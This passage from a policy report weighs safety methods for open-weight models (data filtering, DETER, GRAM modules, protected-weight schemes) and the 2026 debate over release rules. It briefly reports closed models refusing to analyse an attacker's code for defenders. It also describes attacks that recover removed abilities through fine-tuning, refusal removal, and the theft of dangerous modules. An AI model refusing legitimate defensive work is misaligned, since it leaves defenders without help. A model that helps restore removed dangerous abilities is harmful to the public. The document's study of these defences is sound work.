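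Two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's training data. The figure isn't comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical text, while *Deep Ignorance* measured how well its model answered specialised questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued their attack, DETER's advantage over word filtering on medical questions disappeared.

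The method also damaged the model's knowledge of related subjects. Its knowledge of biology declined much more than its general knowledge, though less than it did under word filtering or RMU. A developer that used the method to suppress dangerous virology could expect the model to lose some knowledge of legitimate virology too, and would have to decide whether researchers would still want the model.

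### Leaving out a dangerous module

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), a group from AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere, propose keeping knowledge of each dangerous subject in a separate part of the model in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each of these subjects to the layers of the network. Training on virology text, for example, always updates the virology module but updates the shared core only some of the time. Much of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, and the model is much weaker in virology when run without it.

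The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights, trained on general text and code plus a small amount of material on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run produced five versions of the model with different abilities, and these closely matched five models trained separately on filtered data. The method also gave results close to those of data filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights.

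GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the data by subject. They scored each model by how much ordinary training would have produced the same performance, so a lower score was better on the subjects they wanted to remove. On those subjects, the filtered models scored 85% of normal training because they had learned from the unlabelled documents, while GRAM scored 60%. This matters in practice because a real developer will never label all its data correctly.

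Useful abilities declined only slightly. In an earlier experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 94% on the general material and filtering scored 96%. But Roland and colleagues tested resistance with only about half a million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the removed ability. They also did not test how well the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They accept that no method may be able to separate dangerous and useful skills that overlap heavily.

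They suggest that a developer could delete the dangerous modules before publishing a model. It could then offer the complete model to approved customers on its own servers. The developer would still need strong weight security, because a thief who stole a dangerous module could add it to the published model.

A module is also easier to steal than a whole model. Each module in the main experiment held about 6% as many weights as the model. At that ratio, the module for a one-terabyte model would take about 17 hours to copy at one megabyte a second, while the full model would take more than 11 days. A developer that relied on slow connections to stop theft would need a much lower speed limit for the modules.

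Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called modular training promising. He argues that testing should settle whether developers can make open models safe enough, rather than anyone deciding in advance. The experiments so far with filtering, DETER and GRAM justify more research, but they are too small to show that a frontier model would pass such tests.

### Between open and closed release

A developer that cannot yet show its model is safe to publish may be able to stage the release. It first gives limited access to the model, watches how people use it, and can change its safeguards or plans before it publishes the weights. Moonshot AI left little time for this, because its deadline for publishing K3's weights was 11 days after the model's launch. AISI planned to run its usual tests on K3 only after the weights came out, when a bad result could no longer stop the release. A trial period on the company's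 servers also can't show what people will do after modifying the weights, so it does not replace a worst-case test.

Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that developers might give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as institutions restrict access to medical databases. This would let a laboratory run a model on its own machines and study it closely. But the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, and each recipient could leak it or have it stolen. The developer or regulator would have to require every recipient to secure the weights, which a small laboratory might struggle to afford.

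Other researchers have tried to publish weights in a protected form, so that people can run a model but not recover or easily modify the original. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines one such scheme, TaylorMLP. It replaces some of the weights with other numbers that give the same answers but make the model up to eight times slower, which is meant to discourage large-scale abuse.

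Yang and colleagues defined several levels of security that a scheme might offer. The weakest requires only that an attacker cannot recover the original weights. TaylorMLP did not meet even this level, because Yang and colleagues recovered its weights. Cryptographic methods can offer much stronger guarantees, but they make models run many times more slowly, so they are currently too slow for running large models in real time.

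Even a secure scheme would leave some risks. A user could distill the protected model into an unprotected one. Anyone could also ask it dangerous questions in private, so the developer would have to rely on the model to refuse.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Filtering seems most promising for dangerous knowledge that is precise and appears in few documents, such as some knowledge about pathogens. Vaccine makers need much of the same knowledge as weapon makers. But most customers of a general-purpose model don't need detailed virology, and a developer could serve those who do through a closed version.

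Hacking depends more on general skills. Removing refusals did not improve gpt-oss's hacking, because it had never refused those tests, and specialised training helped only slightly. It mainly needed to program well, use tools and persist with long tasks, abilities that developers are trying to improve for ordinary customers. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive hacking skills as an unsolved problem. GRAM does not solve it. Its cybersecurity module learned from research papers, and Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into a computer.

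If the hacking skill has to stay in the model, the developer can still delay publication while defenders use the same skill to fix software flaws, though delay helps much less in biology. A delay of a few weeks may not be enough. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical software flaws disclosed in October 2026 that strained the people who respond to attacks. He sees the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs, but he expects the number of reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

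## What open-weights supporters and safety advocates would accept

Nobody has yet shown that a frontier model can pass a demanding worst-case test and still be worth publishing, so governments have to decide on rules before they know whether this is possible. Whether a rule can be adopted depends on what supporters of open weights and people worried about misuse would each accept. They disagree little about securing unpublished weights, more about testing models before release, and most about letting a government block a release.

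### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, NVIDIA and 24 other companies defended open weights in an open letter, which Microsoft hosts as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), K3's debut prompted the letter while the Trump administration was weighing action against open models.

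James (2026) points out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the letter's original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google, which do sell such access, signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. By September, the letter had more than 250 signatories, according to Slater (2026) in *Supporting Openness & Safety*. They include Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which work on open-source AI, as well as Meta, Amazon and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

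Many of the letter's signatories have money at stake. According to a press account quoted by Techdirt, several of the companies make open models or supply hardware to businesses that use them, and these companies feared that restrictions would hurt their business. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't ask any company to publish its own weights.

The signatories accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibiting open weights, and ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions". They don't explain when a restriction would stop being premature, beyond saying they prefer "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard works poorly for published weights, because nobody can recall them after the first harm.

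The letter contains nothing about a duty to secure unpublished weights, but its signatories warn that closed models "can be breached", which is a reason to have such a duty.

Open-weights supporters' main security argument is that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The Next Web reports that after a break-in at Hugging Face in July, closed American tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, so the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The case shows that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders. It doesn't show that defenders gain more from open weights overall than attackers do, and developers of closed models could fix part of the problem by relaxing their filters for defenders whose identity they have checked.

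The blogger thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that open models can at most make defenders equal to attackers. On this view, defenders need the better model first, because attackers with an equally good one can do a lot of damage before anyone finishes patching. This supports delaying release until the patches are out, but not withholding the model permanently.

### Amodei's reply and Masnick's objection

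On 27 July Dario Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website. He opposes banning open-weight models as a category, and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei wants three other measures: tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He welcomes industry proposals to test the most capable models, wherever they were made, and to entirely exempt weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

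He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but he doesn't agree that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years, even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use.

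The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* answers this kind of worry by arguing that text is not the main obstacle to making such a weapon, since an attacker also needs practical skill, a laboratory, materials and equipment, and has to get past the companies that screen DNA orders. Amodei would settle the matter by testing models before release. Tests can measure how much a model helps a novice with each step, but not how fast a health service would respond, so the two sides could agree on every result and still disagree about whether to publish the model.

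Mike Masnick, writing for Techdirt (2026), objects that Amodei opposes a ban but asks for conditions that would have much the same effect. His objection is mainly to the proposed crackdown on distillation. He argues that it would add nothing to safety, because a safety test would catch a dangerous ability however the model acquired it, and that it would only hold back cheaper competitors.

This is right about misuse, but Amodei supports the crackdown for another reason. He fears that distillation lets China build better models than its chip supply would otherwise allow, whether or not those models are open. Masnick also doubts that K3 owes much to Anthropic's Fable 5. If Chinese developers could build K3 largely without distillation, a crackdown would be far from a ban on good open models. The charge that it is close to a ban is strongest if distillation contributes a great deal, but so is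 Amodei's worry about China.

Masnick's complaint about mandatory testing is milder. He thinks testing is important but expects a legal requirement to become expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford. Exempting weaker models would address his concern for most small developers, but not for a small company that builds a very capable model.

In July, Amodei did not explain what should happen to a model that fails its tests, so critics could easily suspect a hidden ban. Anthropic's later draft bill drew the opposite complaint, that its blocking power was too weak.

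### How the US government's position has changed

In July 2024 NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, considered three policies for the most capable open models: restricting publication, monitoring the models for danger, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring. The magazine Reason quotes NTIA's advice to "refrain from immediately restricting" the weights of the largest systems.

Monitoring meant that the government would keep evaluating models for unacceptable risks and build up the staff and knowledge to act if it found one. NTIA thus kept restriction as an option. It noted that American limits would leave the risks in place if other countries did not adopt similar limits, and that limits based on size could miss harms, because people were already making sexual abuse images with models far smaller than those it was considering restricting. But monitoring requires public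 money and can force companies to disclose information they would rather keep private.

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, encouraged developers to publish open models but left the decision to each developer. It also directed officials to help AI companies protect their work from hackers and insiders, and to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The plan's support for open models doesn't conflict with its security measures because those measures concern what companies keep private.

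Since then the government has intervened more often, mostly against closed models and Chinese developers. It used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026, and its voluntary review of frontier models initially excluded open ones. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction foreign companies that "stole" from American ones through distillation, according to Techdirt.

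Just Security warns that this could lead officials to approve open models from Western developers while banning Chinese ones on unproven claims of distillation. It argues that companies that allege distillation should complain to the International Trade Commission, which investigates unfair import practices. None of these steps has stopped an American company from publishing weights, but supporters of open weights can point out that officials have acted against models without waiting for new legislation.

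### Positions on three separate points

The table sorts these positions, and those of some authors from earlier sections, by what each party has said.

| Party | Securing unpublished weights | Testing before release | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the July letter | Not mentioned | Favour testing by a broad community; propose no duty | Oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions" |
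| AI Frontiers | Not mentioned | Would accept outside evaluation if necessary | Only on confident evidence, when cheaper measures fail |
| Masnick | Not mentioned | Important, but a legal duty could favour large companies | Sceptical of vetting technology in advance |
| Anthropic | Supports a published security plan, as in SB 53 | Mandatory for sufficiently capable models | By court order, in its draft bill |
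| MacCarthy | Not mentioned | Mandatory for open and closed models | Ban models that fail |
| Manhattan Institute | Would let companies cooperate against theft | Independent evaluation | Models must pass before their scheduled release |
| NTIA in 2024 | Not among its three options | Continuous evaluation by the government | Not immediately, but prepare to respond |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Help companies protect their work | Government evaluation of frontier models | Leave the decision to developers |

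Nobody in the table opposes securing unpublished weights, but many haven't addressed the issue, so this falls short of agreement. Better evidence comes from California, where three trade associations sent legislators a long list of objections to SB 53. The published extract covers company size, trade secrets, whistleblowers and fines, among other matters, but includes no objection to requiring developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights.

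### Why SB 53 met less resistance than SB 1047

The two Californian bills test whether exempting weaker models keeps both sides in agreement. SB 1047's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and its critics included start-up investors and open-source organisations, according to Fortune (2024). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, insisted that SB 1047 "doesn't ban open sourcing", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 a year later.

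| Organisation | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI | Warned of harm to open source | Registered neither support nor opposition |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a step in the right direction, with room for improvement |
| Anthropic | Later criticised its "prescriptive technical mandates" | Supported |
| Encode Justice | Supported | Sponsored |
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |

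The 2025 entries come mainly from a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Meta's view appears in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*.

None of the three open-source organisations endorsed SB 53, so it would be too strong to say they accepted it. They may have found the bill harmless or had other priorities, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after late amendments. But all three had campaigned publicly in 2024, when Mozilla published their joint comments on SB 1047, and they signed the July 2026 letter when they again saw a threat to open weights. Their absence from the list of SB 53's opponents in 2025 therefore suggests that the bill worried them much less.

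SB 53's better exemption can't fully explain why it met less opposition than SB 1047. SB 1047's thresholds already excluded the open models of the time, but open-source groups still objected, presumably because they expected later models to cross the thresholds. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts many open-weight developers from its heavier duties, but Meta also softened its position even though it isn't exempt.

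SB 53 changed the duties more than the thresholds. It dropped the limit on release and the shutdown duty, which critics had called a barrier to open source, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *SB 53 FAQs*, a commentary on an earlier draft, explained that the bill would not punish developers for failing to report misuse they could not have known about, or make them responsible for controlling models after public release. Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure.

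Other things had also changed between SB 1047 and SB 53. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that SB 53 drew on a report that Newsom had commissioned. Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, whom Fortune had counted among SB 1047's critics, helped lead that report. According to AI Frontiers, by August 2025 Meta had delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future ones closed. It therefore had less reason than before to fight for open release. Two bills are too few to separate all these causes, but the record fits the view that open-source groups care more about what a law requires than about how many models it exempts.

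Exemptions can even create opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that SB 53 put its main duties on large companies and so missed small developers, such as DeepSeek, that could build equally dangerous models. They wanted a law based on the risk of each model. Many safety advocates would agree, although an association that represents large companies also has an interest in regulating their smaller competitors.

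Both sides criticized New York's RAISE Act, which as first passed limited the release of dangerous models. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reports that a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and that Anthropic's Jack Clark considered it vague and a real risk to smaller companies. So a company that wants mandatory tests may still oppose a particular limit on release.

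### When an open developer reaches the frontier

An exemption for weaker models gives developers a reason to support a law only while they expect their own models to stay exempt, and some may not expect that for long. A law that covered every model within six months of the frontier would already have covered Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo.

AI Frontiers calls crossing such a line a "regulatory cliff". A developer that had few duties below the line may suddenly face uncertain liability for what strangers do with its model, under standards that regulators wrote with closed models in mind. An open-weight developer approaching the line could hold its model back, or oppose the whole law before its models got that far.

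A legislature could make the cliff less steep by specifying what frontier developers must do. The commentary in AI Frontiers would accept requiring them to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government testers such as CAISI, and write down their reasons for publishing. These requirements overlap with what Amodei wants, so at least one strong defender of open weights and one leading safety advocate would accept much the same test for frontier models.

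They could still part company over the result. Suppose outside testers fine-tune a new open model before its release and find that it helps novices make a dangerous pathogen:

- MacCarthy would ban the model, because he thinks a mandatory review has no teeth if a model that fails can still go on the market.
- Anthropic's draft bill would let the government ask a court for an order.
- AI Frontiers would allow a restriction if the evidence were strong and cheaper measures, such as screening orders for DNA, could not deal with the danger.
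- The signatories of the July letter might disagree among themselves about whether a test result counts as a "demonstrated" harm.

The first three might all lead to a blocked release if the evidence were clear. If it were ambiguous, a cautious regulator would stop the release and AI Frontiers would allow it. A legislature could reduce this disagreement by defining in advance which results count as a failure, for example one that a second laboratory has reproduced. Without such a definition, the developer has to trust whoever can block the release.

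Foreign competitors make it harder for an open-weight developer at the frontier to accept a block on release. The Wilson Center's essay points out that foreign open models will remain available whatever rules the United States sets for its own developers. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and would have to include the Chinese government. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons out of self-interest.

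MacCarthy believes the United States could do a lot on its own to limit access to a banned open model. Most people download open models from a website such as Hugging Face or run them on machines rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. Enforcing a ban through these companies would make a model much less convenient to use, especially one as large as K3. It would not stop a state with its own data centres, so a limit on American releases does more against criminals than against China.

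### Proposals for a settlement

Slater proposes that the law should base each party's duties on its "actual knowledge and control". His example is a Californian law that requires the makers of operating systems to ask users' ages during account setup. The requirement suits Apple or Microsoft but not a volunteer project that distributes a version of Linux and has no user accounts. After open-source groups objected, legislators exempted systems whose licences let people copy, share and modify them.

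The same principle fits much of what a weight-security law would need. A developer would no longer have to keep its weights secret once it had published them and lost control of them, but it would still have to protect its signing key and download page.

The principle still allows a limit on release. Just before publication, a developer knows its test results and fully controls whether anyone else gets the model. A safety advocate could reasonably conclude that the developer should be responsible for the decision at that point. The exemption in the age-check law would also be a poor precedent for AI, because other companies can still check users' ages, whereas nobody can restore the safeguards on a copy that someone runs in private. Slater himself does not want open technology to be fully exempt from regulation.

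The leading AI companies want to work together against theft and distillation, but competitors who cooperate risk breaking antitrust law. The Manhattan Institute proposes that Congress give them legal protection (a safe harbour). In return, companies that used it would release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

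This trade ties security to openness, so each side gets something it wants. It would also address one reason the institute gives for developers' reliance on Chinese models, which is that American open releases are too irregular to plan around. The schedule is the weak point. A company that had promised a release by a set date would have a reason to press the evaluators for a quick pass, and if its model failed, it would be in breach unless the agreement allowed delays. The trade would also leave out open-weight developers that have no use for the safe harbour. And since the companies would be publishing within an open ecosystem that stays behind the frontier, the trade does little to settle what happens when an open model becomes the strongest one.

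Tiered release addresses that case more directly. NTIA described a version in which a developer gradually gives more people access as it learns about the risks, though such a trial can't replace a worst-case test.

A legislature could instead set the tiers by tested ability. Developers could publish models clearly below a danger threshold without permission. Models near the threshold would need an outside evaluation and a short, fixed waiting period. Developers could offer models above it only as a service until someone found a way to make the weights safe. Amodei's exemption for weaker models fits the lowest tier, and the evaluations that AI Frontiers would accept fit the middle one. The July letter offers little support for the highest tier, though its signatories might accept that tier more easily if the threshold were high and few models had ever crossed it.

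### Making a security law easier to trust

Supporters of open weights have a reason to distrust security laws. Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, wrote of SB 1047 that legislation can restrict open innovation indirectly without the scrutiny an explicit restriction would get. Supporters who remember that bill will be suspicious of a new duty to "secure" weights, whatever its sponsors intend.

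The easiest remedy is explicit wording. *What policy makers need to know about AI* criticizes SB 1047 for repeatedly using the words "deploy" and "release" without defining either. A security law could define both, and add that a developer who publishes its own weights does not breach the duty to secure them and no longer owes that duty for those weights. Safety advocates would lose nothing unless they were relying on the security law to stop releases, which is what their critics suspect.

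Wording that protects open release should be in a bill's first draft. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener amended SB 1047 to limit some duties to models "controlled by the developer", and presented the amendments as a response to the open-source community. Many critics had already seen a version that might have made open release illegal, and they still believed the bill would damage open models.

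Putting security and release into separate bills would also help, because a legislator could vote to protect unpublished weights without voting for a power to block publication. Courts might also treat the two bills differently. Some people told NTIA that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech, as some courts have found for software code, while others dispute this. If courts ruled that publishing weights is protected, they might strike down a limit on release, but they would probably uphold a duty to guard unpublished weights because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing.

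Safety advocates may resist putting security requirements and limits on release in separate bills, because a popular security measure could help a less popular limit pass. But combining them could also cause both to fail. Anthropic faced this risk in July, when Masnick judged its testing proposal partly by the distillation proposal beside it. Separate bills can't rule out a later ban, and SB 53 shows that a single bill can work if it contains no limit on release. Separate bills would matter most in Congress, where the FRONTIER Act combines security duties with emergency powers.

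An expiry date would address the fear that a restriction written for one generation of models will outlive its purpose. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) objected that the bill did not require officials to update its computing thresholds as AI proved safe. SB 53 partly meets this objection. From 2027, a state department must consult the open-source community and others, and recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. But the department can only recommend changes, and those changes could make the law stricter.

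An automatic expiry date suits a limit on release better than a security duty. To renew a power to block publication that lapsed after three years, its supporters would have to show that it had stopped something dangerous without holding back harmless models. But companies would hesitate to build secure facilities that take years to finish if the security duty lapsed on the same schedule, and attackers would face weaker defences. Congress could therefore make the duty to protect unpublished weights permanent and require a new vote to keep any power over publication.
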